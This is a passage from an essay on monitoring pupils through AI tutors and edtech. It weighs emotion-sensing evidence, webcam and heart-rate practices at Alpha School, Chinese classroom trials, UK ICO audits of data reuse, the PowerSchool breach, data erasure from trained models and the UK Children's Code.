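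The objection that the ban misses text-based tutors is stronger. A school has the same power over a pupil whether the software reads her face or her messages, and a label of "anxious" can follow her just as easily in either case. Text also tends to reveal more than a webcam does, and conversational tutors are far more common in schools than cameras that detect boredom. One of the Act's reasons applies less to text, since "I'm lost" is better evidence of confusion than a frown. But if the ban is based on the school's power over pupils, as Kupiec argues, better evidence shouldn't exempt text-based tutors.

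Simply extending the ban to text would cause problems, however. A conversational tutor that ignored "I hate this, I'm so stupid" would be a worse tutor, and it might also have to ignore a message about suicide. A better rule would restrict what the software does with what it infers about a child's emotions. It would allow the tutor to reply kindly, offer an easier problem and alert an adult to signs of serious danger, but not to score the child's mood, store the score or show it to a teacher.

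## When continuous monitoring is justified

Outside the EU's schools, a company can often lawfully sell a tutor that watches a pupil's face for a whole lesson. Whether a school or a parent should want such a tutor is a separate question. European courts use a proportionality test to decide whether a measure that intrudes on someone's rights is justified, and it works well for schools too. It asks:

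1. Is the aim legitimate?
2. Does the monitoring serve that aim?
3. Would something less intrusive do about as well?
4. Is the gain worth the cost to the people monitored?

Monitoring is justified only if it passes every step. Lawyers call the search for a less intrusive option the necessity test, and they call the final weighing proportionality in the narrow sense. Under the GDPR, a formal impact assessment must cover both. The closest rule in American law is COPPA's ban on collecting more data than an activity reasonably requires.

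Whether continuous monitoring is justified depends largely on how the school words its aim. If the school wants "to know how engaged every pupil is at every moment", only continuous monitoring will meet that aim, because the aim is itself a description of continuous monitoring. If it wants to help a girl who is stuck on fractions, a run of wrong answers may be enough information. The aim should be something the girl would recognise as a benefit, and whoever wants to monitor her should supply the evidence for doing so.

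The tutor's ordinary log is easy to justify, because the tutor can't adapt without it and it reveals little as long as the school uses it only to teach the child. A webcam that films the child throughout the lesson is justified only if it adds something useful to that log.

### Whether emotion-aware tutors help pupils learn

Pupils' boredom is a good reason to want a tutor that notices feelings. Ryan Baker, Sidney D'Mello and colleagues reported in 2010 that boredom tended to persist and was associated with poorer learning and with attempts to get answers by exploiting the software. A human tutor who saw a pupil losing interest would change the exercise.

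D'Mello and Arthur Graesser built this ability into AutoTutor, a program that discusses a subject with the student in ordinary language. The new version looked for boredom, confusion and frustration in the student's face, posture and conversation. When it detected any of these, an animated character offered encouragement and blamed the difficulty on the material or on itself, never on the student.

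In an experiment published in 2010, researchers randomly assigned 84 American college students to the supportive version of the tutor or the regular one for two half-hour sessions on computer literacy. In the second session, students who had started with little knowledge learned more from the supportive version, by about 0.7 standard deviations. This is a large effect, enough to put the average student in that group ahead of about three-quarters of comparable students who used the regular one. But the effect did not appear in the first session, and students who already knew more did not benefit in either session. *Empathetic AI for Empowering Resilience in Games* (2023) describes the same split between students with less and more knowledge.

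This result is promising for beginners, but it comes from about twenty students in each of the groups compared, all of them adults in a laboratory. The study also can't show whether the sensing helped or only the encouragement did, because no group received the same encouragement at random moments or after every second wrong answer. The camera and posture sensor may have contributed very little.

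A later experiment by D'Mello and colleagues addressed this problem for attention sensing. An eye tracker tracked the eyes of 104 people as they read from a screen. When the software classified a reader as mind wandering, it displayed a question about the page. Each person in the control group was paired with one of these readers and got questions on the same pages, regardless of their own attention. The sensing recovered some of the comprehension lost to mind wandering, about half a standard deviation, but only under certain conditions.

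Newer trials have mostly gone back to the weaker design. *MathBuddy* (2025) describes a language-model maths tutor that estimates a student's emotions from their messages and face. Each participant used the tutor with and without the emotion feature, and took multiple-choice tests before and after. Average satisfaction was generally higher with the feature on, but that doesn't show that students learned more.

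*Decoding Student Minds* (2025) credits MathBuddy with better tutoring replies, but criticises emotion-aware systems that combine several signals for not testing what each one contributes. Unless researchers remove one signal at a time, nobody can tell whether a student's face added anything to the words she typed. Combining help with the content and emotional support improved both learning and well-being in work by Liu and colleagues that the paper cites, and a tutor can offer that kind of support without a camera.

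Studies of some older systems did report gains in maths. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2018) describes on-screen companions that respond to a learner's emotions. In studies it describes, students who used one understood more maths, took more interest in it and were less bored. Here too, the students got a friendly character and emotion sensing together.

Tutoring software can also work well without watching anyone's face. Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* describes a randomised experiment in a Harvard physics course, where students using an AI tutor had more than twice the median learning gains of students taught by active learning in class. The article also cites a 2025 review of 28 studies with nearly 5,000 school pupils, which found that AI tutors generally helped but had a negligible advantage over simpler tutoring software. If adding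 AI to tutoring software makes so little difference, a vendor that also wants to add a camera should have to show that the camera itself improves learning.

A school could test fairly cheaply whether the camera improves learning. It could give one group of pupils encouragement triggered by the camera and another group the same encouragement triggered by wrong answers, then compare their test results a month later. Until someone does this with children, we can say at most that emotion sensing may help struggling beginners.

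### What being watched does to pupils

The most thorough evidence on how being watched affects performance comes from psychology laboratories. In 1983 Charles Bond and Linda Titus combined the results of 241 studies, which had nearly 24,000 participants in total. In the presence of others, people did simple tasks a little faster and complex tasks more slowly and less accurately. Adding fractions is a complex task for a child who is still learning to do it. The effects were small, explaining at most about 3% of the variation in performance, and the observers were people rather than software.

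Electronic monitoring at work resembles monitoring by AI tutoring systems in that software does the watching. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples and found no sign that workplace monitoring improved performance on average, and a slight increase in stress. These findings may not apply to pupils, but they offer little support for a vendor's promise that monitoring will raise performance.

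Privacy also affects whether people ask for help. In 1988 Stuart Karabenick and John Knapp found that college students working on a difficult task sought help more often when they could ask a computer privately than when they had to ask a person. This is one of the best arguments for AI tutors, because a girl who is too embarrassed to ask her teacher what a denominator is can ask the software. If she knows her teacher reads the chat, she may be too embarrassed to ask there too.

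Similarly, the university students in Han and colleagues' study preferred hints from the system to a teacher coming over to help, partly because they feared embarrassment in front of others. Han and colleagues also warn that students who feel uncomfortable may change their behaviour to please or deceive the system, which would make its estimates less accurate.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, surveyed high school students in 2021. Of these, 58% agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew someone was monitoring them online, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. These are self-reports, and a school might reasonably have discouraged some of the searches the students gave up. But Jonathon Penney found a similar effect in adults' actual behaviour. Views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics,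 which are legal to read, fell by about 20% after the press revealed mass surveillance by the US government in 2013.

Researchers have measured small effects of monitoring on performance and stress, and larger ones on asking for help and looking things up, mostly in adults and older teenagers. A classroom camera could plausibly make a twelve-year-old ask fewer questions, hide her mistakes or trust her teacher less, but nobody has shown this in a controlled trial of emotion sensing with children.

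The aim of monitoring also affects how much intrusion is acceptable. Thousands of American schools monitor pupils' accounts and devices for signs of suicide, self-harm or violence, and preventing a death justifies far more intrusion than preventing inattention. The data must still be secure. Newsday reports that journalists from The Seattle Times and The Associated Press investigating such software inadvertently received access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, which anyone with the link could read.

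### Siblings, classmates and bedrooms

Software that logs a pupil's answers records other people only if she writes about them, but a camera or microphone records whoever is nearby. Any harm to those people should count in deciding whether monitoring is justified, even though they gain nothing from her lesson.

The best-known case began in 2009 in Lower Merion, a school district in Pennsylvania. Youth Today (2025) reports that the district secretly took some 66,000 images through school laptop webcams, including one of a boy asleep in bed. Officials accused the same boy of dealing drugs after his webcam photographed him at home holding what turned out to be a sweet.

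The district had installed the software to find missing laptops, which is a legitimate aim, and a photograph may occasionally show who has one. But a laptop's network address can often help locate it without showing anyone's bedroom, and the district had not told families that it could take pictures. The small chance of recovering a computer did not justify secretly taking thousands of photographs of children at home.

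In 2022 a federal judge in Ohio applied similar reasoning to a much shorter recording, holding that a public university had carried out an unreasonable search by making a student scan his bedroom with his webcam before an online exam. The judge accepted that preventing cheating was a legitimate aim but pointed out that the university had other ways to do it. The ruling rests on the Fourth Amendment, which restrains public bodies, so it doesn't bind private schools or the companies that parents hire.

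Developers can reduce bystanders' exposure by blurring the background or by processing the video on the laptop and deleting each frame immediately. A child can't check that either of these works, but she can see whether a plastic shutter covers the lens.

### Alpha School's cameras

At Alpha School, an American network of private schools, pupils spend about two hours each morning on adaptive software and the afternoon in workshops on "life skills". According to Scientific American, most campuses charge $40,000 to $75,000 a year, and the company planned to grow to roughly 50 campuses this autumn. It is also starting to test versions of its model in three public schools. In Texas Standard's *AI school offers challenge to public education*, co-founder MacKenzie Price describes Alpha as a for-profit private school, which suggests that COPPA applies to its online data collection from pupils under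 13. FERPA would apply only to schools that receive federal education funds.

Alpha's privacy policy divides monitoring of pupils' computers into two levels. The basic level covers the websites and apps a pupil opens, continuous video of her screen, the computer's audio, and whether she is using the keyboard and mouse, though not which keys she presses. The extended level adds sound from the microphone and continuous webcam video, which the system can review for eye contact and body language. Alpha compares the recordings to the "game film" that professional athletes study.

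Parents can refuse the extended level or limit it to school, and Alpha keeps these recordings for a shorter time. But the policy warns that classmates' devices may still record a child whose parents have refused, and that there is "no expectation of privacy" at school. Parental authority can't justify that recording, because the parents who accepted the classmates' cameras have no authority over that child.

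WIRED investigated the school in October 2025 and reported that Alpha used eye-tracking programs and monitored pupils at home unless their parents opted out, according to terryu's summary, *Five Stories Buried in WIRED’s Bombshell Alpha School Investigation*. One girl told WIRED that she was working on her bed one night when the system flagged her for an "anti-pattern", Alpha's term for misusing the learning apps. It sent her a webcam video of herself in pyjamas, talking to her younger sister. Price told WIRED that the girl's mother had "a huge difference in philosophy" with the school, and that Alpha is "not for everyone".

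Former pupils gave similar accounts to the education writer Benjamin Riley. In Riley (2026), *FOURTH REPORT*, one says pupils had to keep the camera on and couldn't tape over it, and that people outside the United States watched them through their computers. Riley also quotes a former pupil who remembered software that tracked facial expressions and kept reporting sadness, which the pupil thought was fair after crying every day. A former pupil also says the system flagged children who looked away from the screen but counted jiggling the mouse as thinking.

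Riley openly criticizes Alpha's approach to education, his sources are anonymous, and he cautions that practices changed often and differed between campuses. His sources' accounts are therefore weak evidence of what every Alpha pupil experiences today, but they are consistent with Alpha's own description of using webcams to check for signs of engagement.

Alpha's data security is also disputed. Privacy International's *AI school generates harmful lesson plans*, which summarises an investigation by 404 Media, says Alpha stored videos of pupils in a Google Drive folder open to anyone with the link. 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* drew on former employees and internal documents. In a statement carried by WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026), Alpha's spokesperson said the school "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading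 claims" in the report, including those about student privacy.

Alpha legitimately wants to know whether a pupil is struggling with the material or with something else, and to catch cheating. Screen recordings probably help, because a coach who watches a pupil's attempt at a problem may see where the pupil went wrong. They would help just as much if they covered only the learning apps during lessons.

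The continuous webcam is much harder to defend. Pupils at Alpha have strong test results, but Andrew McEachin, a researcher who helped to develop the tests, told Scientific American that the scores may reflect who attends the school. Alpha has not released the underlying data, and even if the programme as a whole raised scores, that wouldn't show that the webcam helped. Alpha also offers to teach pupils whose parents refuse the webcam, so by its own account it doesn't need it. Filming a short exam may be reasonable, but filming a girl in her bedroom in case she gets distracted isn't worth the intrusion on her or her sister. Home recording should at least be off unless a family asks for it.

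### The heart-rate exercise

*SPECIAL REPORT* (Riley, September 2026) described posts by Alpha students about an eight-week "boot camp" at the start of high school. By his reconstruction, students wore heart-rate monitors while they sat in front of classmates and watched recorded videos of their parents criticising them. One student wrote that their hands shook for the rest of the afternoon. Riley thought AI had at least partly written some of the posts, but concluded after investigating that the accounts were genuine.

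Alpha School's *Alpha High Bootcamp* lists 18 life-skills tests, each with unlimited attempts. In one, a student listens to at least three pieces of critical feedback from her parents and passes by bringing her heart rate back to within 10% of its resting level. There is no evidence that the heart-rate readings go to the AI tutor or influence which exercises it sets.

Alpha has also explained its reasons, which Riley (2026) quotes in *FOLLOW-UP REPORT*. The school believes most teenagers take criticism as a sign that something is uniquely wrong with them. It argues that with an objective measure, students don't have to wonder whether they really succeeded, as they might if a teacher judged them.

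Learning to take criticism is a good aim for a school, but heart rate, though objective, reveals little about what a student does with feedback. One student whose post appears in Wilkins (2026), *AI School Hooking Children Up to Heart Monitor in Front of Class*, had a resting rate of 80 beats a minute, so the student had to get down to 88 or below to pass. Standing up can raise a pulse by more than eight beats. A student could pass by thinking about football while his father talked, or fail after listening carefully and deciding to change something.

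Alpha could lose very little by replacing the monitor and the audience with a private conversation in which the student tells a teacher what she heard and what she plans to do about it. This would test the skill more directly, collect no body data, and avoid exposing her parents' criticism and her reaction to classmates. Unlimited attempts make failing less final, but a student who keeps failing has to keep repeating the exercise.

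### Cameras and headbands in Chinese schools

Two Chinese trials monitored whole classes. In spring 2018, Hangzhou No. 11 High School tried a system with three cameras above the blackboard that scanned the class every 30 seconds. It sorted pupils' faces into seven expressions, such as happy, angry and surprised, and their behaviour into six kinds, such as writing or slumping on the desk. The school said it stored the statistics but not the images, and that pupils behaved better after about a month.

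Better behaviour helps a teacher with forty pupils, but the improvement was the school's own impression, and pupils can look attentive without learning. One pupil told local media that he no longer dared to let his mind wander because he felt mysterious eyes on him. He may have been learning more, or just making sure he faced the board. A teacher can see that a pupil is asleep without three cameras, and a short quiz would show who had followed the lesson.

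At a primary school in Jinhua, Zhejiang province, pupils wore headbands made by BrainCo, a company founded in the United States. A light on the forehead showed whether the software classified the child as concentrating. Teachers and parents received attention scores.

Helping children to concentrate is a legitimate aim, but an attention score can't show what a child is concentrating on. The headband's light added to the harm by showing the whole class an unreliable judgement about each child. A parent who saw a low score might punish a child when the cause was a loose electrode. If a child has serious trouble concentrating, a specialist can assess her in private, without putting headbands on all her classmates.

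Neither approach became settled policy. In September 2019, China's Ministry of Education said it would curb and regulate facial recognition in schools, and an official urged schools to collect as little student data as possible. The following month, after video of the headbands angered the public, local education officials told the Jinhua school to stop using them. The objections came after children had worn the devices. A school that had asked the four questions first would probably have abandoned both plans, since neither came with evidence that it improved learning.

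### Monitoring that could pass

The same questions can support monitoring when the need is specific and the child benefits directly. If the boy who doesn't speak has tried turning over a card when he needs a break but still panics in class, a wristband that alerts his teaching assistant to a sharp rise in physiological arousal might be worth trying.

The school could test the wristband on him for two weeks. The assistant would note when he seemed close to panic, without seeing the alerts, and the school would compare her notes with the device's record. If most alerts came after he had run up the stairs, the school should give up the idea. If they reliably came a few minutes before he panicked, the monitoring would serve its aim, and how well the device worked for him would matter much more than its general accuracy.

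In the EU, the school would still have to satisfy the narrow medical exception to the ban on emotion recognition. It should also send the alert only to the assistant, delete the pupil's pulse data when the trial ends, and let him take the wristband off. The wristband records only him, whereas a camera in the same room would record his classmates all day.

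## Reuse, retention and loss of pupils' data

If a school deletes a pupil's pulse readings when a wristband trial ends, nobody can later reuse or steal them. Most records about pupils last much longer. Privacy International's *From Playground to Database* describes how a child's digital record in England begins at birth and in many cases continues well into adulthood.

### Three limits on a record that begins at five

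Article 5 of the British version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), contains three principles that restrict what a controller can do with data. Purpose limitation requires the controller to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation limits the data to what those purposes require. Storage limitation lets the controller keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require, with exceptions for archiving, research and statistics.

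These principles apply to adults too, but each matters more for a young child. An adult who applies for a loan can roughly guess what the bank will do with the form. When a five-year-old starts school in 2026, nobody can list the uses that companies will have found for her reading scores by the time she turns 18 in 2039. Purpose limitation means that her parents don't have to predict those uses, because each new one needs its own justification.

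Minimisation matters more for children because small excesses add up. If every tool a pupil uses collects one unnecessary fact about her each year, then at 48 tools a year, the American average, her schooling produces 624 such facts over 13 years. Storage limits matter more because children change quickly. A note that she couldn't sit still at five is poor evidence of how she behaves at 15, but someone who finds it in her file may not allow for that.

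The British government itself lost control of records of this kind. The Department for Education is responsible for a database that holds learning records on up to 28 million people aged 14 and over and keeps them for 66 years. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found that the department let a training company keep its access to the database after the company said it was now trading as Trustopia. According to the ICO's *Department for Education warned after gambling companies benefit from learning records database* (2022), Trustopia was in fact a screening firm whose age checks helped gambling companies confirm that customers were over 18. It searched for 22,000 learners between 2018 and 2020, at a time when 12,600 organisations had access to the database. The department learned of the misuse from a newspaper.

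### One frustration score and its later uses

Suppose the twelve-year-old's AI tutor in England infers from her typing that she is frustrated. It gives her a frustration score of 0.8 and offers her an easier problem. The school is the data controller, and the purpose of the processing is to teach her fractions.

That evening, the company counts frustration scores for each exercise. It is still helping the school to teach if it does this to tell her school which exercises upset the class, but using the counts to improve the product for all its customers is a new purpose. The ICO's *The Children’s code and education technologies (edtech)* classifies product development as one of a provider's own commercial purposes.

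Using data for a new purpose can still be lawful. The ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse* tells controllers to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the relationship in which they collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person, and any safeguards. A use that would surprise the person, or affect her in a way the controller can't justify, is probably incompatible. Counting instances of frustration in each exercise might be compatible if the company kept only totals, but the company would still need its own legal basis and should have the school's permission. Bristows' *Data Re-use* cites French guidance under which a processor may reuse data only if the controller has explicitly agreed and the new purpose is compatible.

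Six months later, the company adds the girl's typing record, labelled 0.8, to a training set for a new frustration detector. This is a second new purpose for the data, and few families would expect it. If she typed slowly because her hands were cold, the label is wrong and the detector will learn from the error.

The company could argue that this is research. British law treats reusing data for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose, unless the controller relied on consent to collect the data. A 2025 Act confirms that research can be commercial. But the company would need safeguards, and it couldn't use the research rules to justify decisions about particular pupils.

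Three years later, the girl's school buys a feature from the same company that recommends which maths set each pupil should join. It takes her old frustration scores into account and recommends a lower set. This third new purpose is the hardest to justify, because a score meant to choose her next exercise now affects what she will learn for a year. The new detector can also affect a boy she has never met, if training on her record led it to classify slow typing as frustration. His rights over his own data don't extend to her record.

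### What the ICO found at 28 providers

Edtech providers commonly reuse pupils' data. The ICO's *Edtech examined* (2026), published on 24 June, reports on audits of 28 providers in 2024 and 2025. The providers supplied school administration systems, safeguarding and behaviour tools, learning platforms and classroom apps. According to Mills & Reeve's *Edtech* (2026), the auditors watched technical demonstrations, examined contracts, privacy notices and impact assessments, and questioned the providers in person or in writing.

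The providers took part in the audits voluntarily and may be more careful than companies that don't agree to an inspection, so practice elsewhere could be worse. The sample is small, but the providers estimate that more than 70% of UK schools used the audited learning and behaviour systems (Turner, *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children’s Data*). The audits did not cover generative AI assistants or software that monitors pupils' devices, so they offer little direct evidence about conversational tutors.

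Leiu, in *ICO spotlight on Edtech*, and Turner give these figures:

| Finding | Share of providers |
|---|---|
| Were controllers for some uses of children's data without recognising it | almost 70% |
| Could not show that schools or children had instructed or authorised reuse | about 70% |
| Had contracts with schools that lacked detail or required terms | about 70% |
| Had unclear or unjustified retention periods | about 70% |
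| Had not properly considered data minimisation | almost 50% |
| Had carried out no impact assessment | over 40% |
| Could not show how children's privacy had shaped product decisions | nearly 80% |

Four separate findings each come to about 70%, or roughly 20 companies, so they are easy to mix up. Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools* describes the second as a failure to show that the school or child had given consent. Turner's "instructed or authorised" is better, because a school normally gives a processor instructions, and a consent form wouldn't by itself make the reuse lawful. According to the accounts, some providers trained AI on pupils' data, but none of the four findings means that 70% did.

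Most companies correctly saw themselves as processors when they supplied their main product. Their mistake was to see themselves the same way when they also used the data for analytics, product development or AI training. Freeths' *The ICO's EdTech audit* traces many of the other failings to this mistake. A company that thinks it is only a processor sees no need to find its own legal basis, tell families what it is doing or assess the risks to children.

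Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection* reports that some subcontractors' terms let them keep children's data for AI training, and that some providers discovered this only during the audit. A school would not have found these terms by reading its own contract. One provider had sold anonymised pupil profiles to education researchers. In another case, a company described data as anonymised although it could still be linked to a person.

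The audits also found design choices that exposed more data than necessary. Some classroom apps collected pupils' ethnicity, health conditions or eligibility for free school meals, and some made these fields mandatory. Some companies released AI features without adequate safeguards or switched new features on by default. Most providers set one retention period for all schools, and a few kept data indefinitely. But one provider banned internal reuse and tested its products on synthetic data, so at least some companies can develop software without real pupils' records.

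The ICO made 596 recommendations, and the providers accepted 98% of them. It is following up with the 12 providers whose risks it considered highest. It received no evidence of actual harm to children, but this is weak reassurance because families and schools usually didn't know about the reuse. The ICO did not name the companies, so families and schools still can't find out which ones were involved. It had already refused a request for the names of the companies it audited in 2024 and their audit results (ICO, *IC-393131-T1Y4*, 2025).

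An earlier investigation, published by Human Rights Watch in 2022, did name products. It covered more than 160 edtech products that 49 governments had recommended during the pandemic. Researchers examined the products' code and the data the products sent. They found that 89% appeared to put children's rights at risk or infringe them, and that many sent children's data to advertising companies. Governments had chosen these products in an emergency, and many of the products have since changed, so the study is poor evidence of what an AI tutor does in 2026. But its method could detect data flows that a company had left out of its documents or didn't know about.

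### The PowerSchool breach

Data that a company keeps can also be stolen. PowerSchool, an American company, sells the software in which thousands of school districts store pupils' records. In December 2024 it discovered that a hacker had copied many of these records. Matthew Lane, a college student in Massachusetts, used an employee's login details to get in and demanded $2.85 million in bitcoin, according to K-12 Dive. The ransom demand included a threat to release names, email addresses, phone numbers and medical information, Global News reports. The stolen files also included some people's Social Security numbers.

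Raymond, who covered the case for Reuters, reports that the breach affected more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) gives a total of nearly 50 million people from 4,700 districts. American public schools have about 50 million pupils, and many of those schools don't use PowerSchool, so the higher figure would have to include many former pupils. Toronto's school board, also a customer, warned that the stolen records could go back to 1985. Deleting old records would have left Lane with far fewer people's data, though it wouldn't have kept him out.

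PowerSchool paid a ransom to stop Lane from publishing the data. Months later, several school districts received new threats based on the same records. Lane pleaded guilty, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay about $14 million in restitution. Canada's privacy commissioner had ended an investigation that July, satisfied with PowerSchool's response. In March 2026 another American judge allowed negligence claims to proceed against Movate, a PowerSchool contractor. Courts can compensate pupils, but nobody can make the stolen data secret again or replace a child's medical history the way a bank replaces a stolen card number.

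A smaller breach at Illuminate Education, another American provider, had similar causes. In 2021 a hacker entered its network using the login of someone who had left the company years earlier. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Settlement Against Illuminate Education Highlights Expanding Enforcement of Student Data Privacy Laws* reports that the hacker reached data on pupils' race, disabilities and medical conditions, and that the company agreed in November 2025 to pay three states $5.1 million. The following month, the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement that required Illuminate to delete data it didn't need.

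### Erasing a childhood record

The GDPR also lets people request deletion themselves. Article 17 of the UK GDPR, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, generally requires a controller to erase data if it no longer needs the data, has used it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. A separate ground covers data collected through online services offered directly to a child.

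The right to have data erased belongs to the child, even if a parent gave the consent. The ICO's *What data protection rights do children have?* says that a request is more likely to succeed if the data dates from childhood, and that erasing data should be as easy as providing it was. A gaming platform must delete a child's data when she closes her account, if it no longer needs the data, but a social worker can refuse to delete notes about a child's neglect at home because the law requires a record.

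At 18, the girl could ask for her frustration score to be erased. Her old school could refuse if it still needed the score for its public task, but it would struggle to justify keeping a record of her frustration with fractions at age twelve. The company can't use that defence for a copy it kept to develop products. If it never had a legal basis for keeping the copy, she can have it erased on that ground alone. But she would have to know the copy exists, and the ICO's findings suggest she probably wouldn't.

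COPPA's 2025 rule requires companies to delete children's data even if no one asks them to. A company may keep the data only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose for which it collected them, and never indefinitely. It must publish a written policy that gives its reasons for keeping the data and a timetable for deleting them. The rule sets no maximum period, so a company could choose ten years and try to justify it.

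### Why a trained model keeps what it learned

Deleting a record doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it. Suppose the company's model is just the average frustration score of 100 pupils, which is 0.40, and the girl's score was 0.80. If the company deletes her score from its database, the average it has stored remains 0.40. To remove her influence, it has to recalculate the average for the other 99 pupils:

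(100 × 0.40 − 0.80) / 99 ≈ 0.396

A neural network contains millions or billions of numbers. Training adjusts them a little after each batch of examples, and each adjustment depends on the ones before it, so the company can't simply subtract the effect of the girl's record. The surest method is to train the model again without it, which can be very expensive. Developers can reduce the cost if they plan ahead. In a method published in 2021, they divide the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine the results, so deleting a record means retraining only the model that used it. Other methods alter the finished model so that it behaves like one trained without the record, but it is hard to check whether they have worked.

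One pupil's score among millions usually has a tiny effect on a trained model and reveals nothing about the pupil. Chat transcripts carry more risk because language models can memorise parts of their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, some with people's names and phone numbers. A model trained on school chats could repeat what a pupil wrote about her parents. The European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators may order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully.

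The Federal Trade Commission has obtained such orders in cases about children. In 2022 it alleged that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had collected data through a weight-loss app for children as young as eight without their parents' permission. The company paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. The 2023 order against Edmodo also covered models built with data for which it had neither parents' consent nor school authorisation. The same year, Amazon paid $25 million over claims that its Alexa assistant had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely. It agreed not to create or improve its products using recordings that parents had asked it to delete.

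These orders are a strong deterrent, because a company that loses the model also loses what it gained from the data. But they came from settlements, so no court has tested them in a contested case. They also suit narrow models better than general ones. If an edtech company's subcontractor had used one district's transcripts to help train a language model that millions of people use, a regulator would be unlikely to order the subcontractor to destroy the model. It is much safer to keep pupils' data out of general models, or to confine it to a small add-on that the company can delete.

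### Whether weak enforcement is the real problem

Most of the failings the ICO found already broke the law. This supports the argument that the rules are adequate but regulators don't enforce them, over the competing argument that data protection law suits adults better than children.

The missing impact assessments, vague contracts and unjustified retention periods fit this explanation. So does the providers' acceptance of 98% of the recommendations, which suggests that most could comply once somebody checked. The ICO also found that security was generally strong. Companies have much more reason to fear a hack that makes the news than a hidden reuse of data that outsiders are unlikely to notice.

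*A socio-legal analysis of the UK governance regimes for schools and EdTech* (2022) described enforcement as looser for edtech companies than for the government's own collection of pupils' data. Even under that stricter regime, the Department for Education received only a reprimand over the gambling checks. The ICO waived a fine of more than £10 million on the grounds that the money would only have gone back to the government, a reason that doesn't apply to companies. The ICO recently fined Reddit £14.47 million over its handling of children's data, according to its *Open letter issued to tech firms to strengthen age checks* (2026), but it published the edtech audit without naming any providers. It has a reason to be lenient with them, because few companies would volunteer for an audit that might end in a fine.

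Other findings fit the diagnosis less well. If about 19 of 28 companies misjudge their legal role, the rule may be too hard to apply, although companies also benefit from getting it wrong. The planned British edtech code could clarify these roles. Schools' weak position is a deeper problem. Under the law, the school is supposed to instruct the company, but most providers didn't even let schools choose how long to keep the data. Jen Persson of the campaign group Defend Digital Me told Schools Week that many schools lack the capacity to discover what the auditors found, a problem that fining schools wouldn't solve.

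Some uses of pupils' data are lawful even under strict enforcement, because the GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data. A company with a lawful basis for anonymising pupils' records could therefore sell the anonymised data indefinitely, and the pupils would have no say. A regulator that checks only documents can also miss what the software does. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten edtech platforms, told the UK Parliament that independent auditors should test how systems behave.

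Weak enforcement explains most of the ICO's findings about reuse and retention, but not why schools have so little control over their suppliers. Publishing the names of companies that fail an audit would help with both problems, because schools could then refuse to buy from them.

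## Duties that do not depend on consent

Under COPPA, a company may not keep a child's data indefinitely, even if a parent agrees. The limit binds the company directly, so it applies whether or not the parent read the notice or felt able to refuse. Security rules and the EU's ban on emotion recognition in schools also apply regardless of consent.

These duties do not require the child to do anything, which is their main advantage over consent. But someone outside the family then has to decide what a company may do with the child's data. That person needs a standard, usually the child's best interests.

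### What best interests means

Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. Those interests must therefore weigh heavily, but other considerations, such as another child's safety, can outweigh them. The article lists courts, public authorities, legislatures and welfare institutions, but not software companies. The UN committee that monitors the Convention asks states, in its 2021 guidance on the digital environment (General Comment 25), to make best interests a primary consideration in how companies design and manage digital services. General comments aren't binding, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the Convention.

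In General Comment 25, the committee also wants states to prohibit practices that interfere with children's freedom of thought, such as emotional analytics. For schools, it warns against technology that records what a child does and shares it with her parents without her knowledge or consent.

A child's best interests can differ from what she or her parents want. Suppose the twelve-year-old is good at fractions and wants the tutor to show her scores to the whole class. Her mother wants it to film every session to check that she is working. A public ranking might please the girl now and embarrass her when the class moves on to algebra, and filming would intrude on her for little benefit. Both wishes are still evidence about what is good for her, because the girl knows what makes her want to practise, and her mother may have noticed that she gives up when nobody is watching.

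A judge in a custody case can assess the best interests of one child, but a company with a million users can't do this for each of them. It has to consider what generally suits children of a given age and allow for exceptions. Most rules that apply best interests to software therefore concern default settings.

### The UK Children's Code

The ICO's Children's Code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code, has applied in full since September 2021. It covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use, including services meant for adults. The first of its 15 standards makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in design. Several others matter for an AI tutor:

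- Privacy settings must be high by default, unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default.
- Profiling must be off by default, with a similar exception, and the company must protect children from any harmful effects.
- The company may collect only the data it needs for the parts of the service that the child is knowingly using.
- The company may not nudge children into giving up data it doesn't need.
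- If parents can monitor the child, she must see an obvious sign when they are doing so.

Profiling that is essential to the core service doesn't need an off switch. An AI tutor can't choose exercises without estimating what a child knows, so an estimate of how well she understands fractions would normally count as essential. A boredom score would not, because the tutor works without one.

Departing from a standard in the UK Children's Code does not in itself break the law, but the Information Commissioner's Office and the courts must take the Code into account. A company that ignored it would struggle to show that it had complied with the UK GDPR. Fines under that law can reach £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

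### When a school's supplier falls outside the Code

If the girl's father downloads the fractions tutor from an app store, the Code applies, even if the maker is a nonprofit. If her school provides the tutor, whether the Code applies depends on how the company uses the data. According to the ICO, it applies if the company uses pupils' data for marketing, for its own product development, or for research that isn't core to the service the school bought. It doesn't apply if the company uses the data only for the school's educational functions and acts solely on the school's instructions, in which case the ICO regards the company as a digital extension of the school.

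Oddly, the Code entitles the girl to high-privacy defaults at home, where she can close the app, but may give her no protection when she uses the same app in class, where she can't. The reasoning is that the school, as controller, will protect her because the UK GDPR still binds it.

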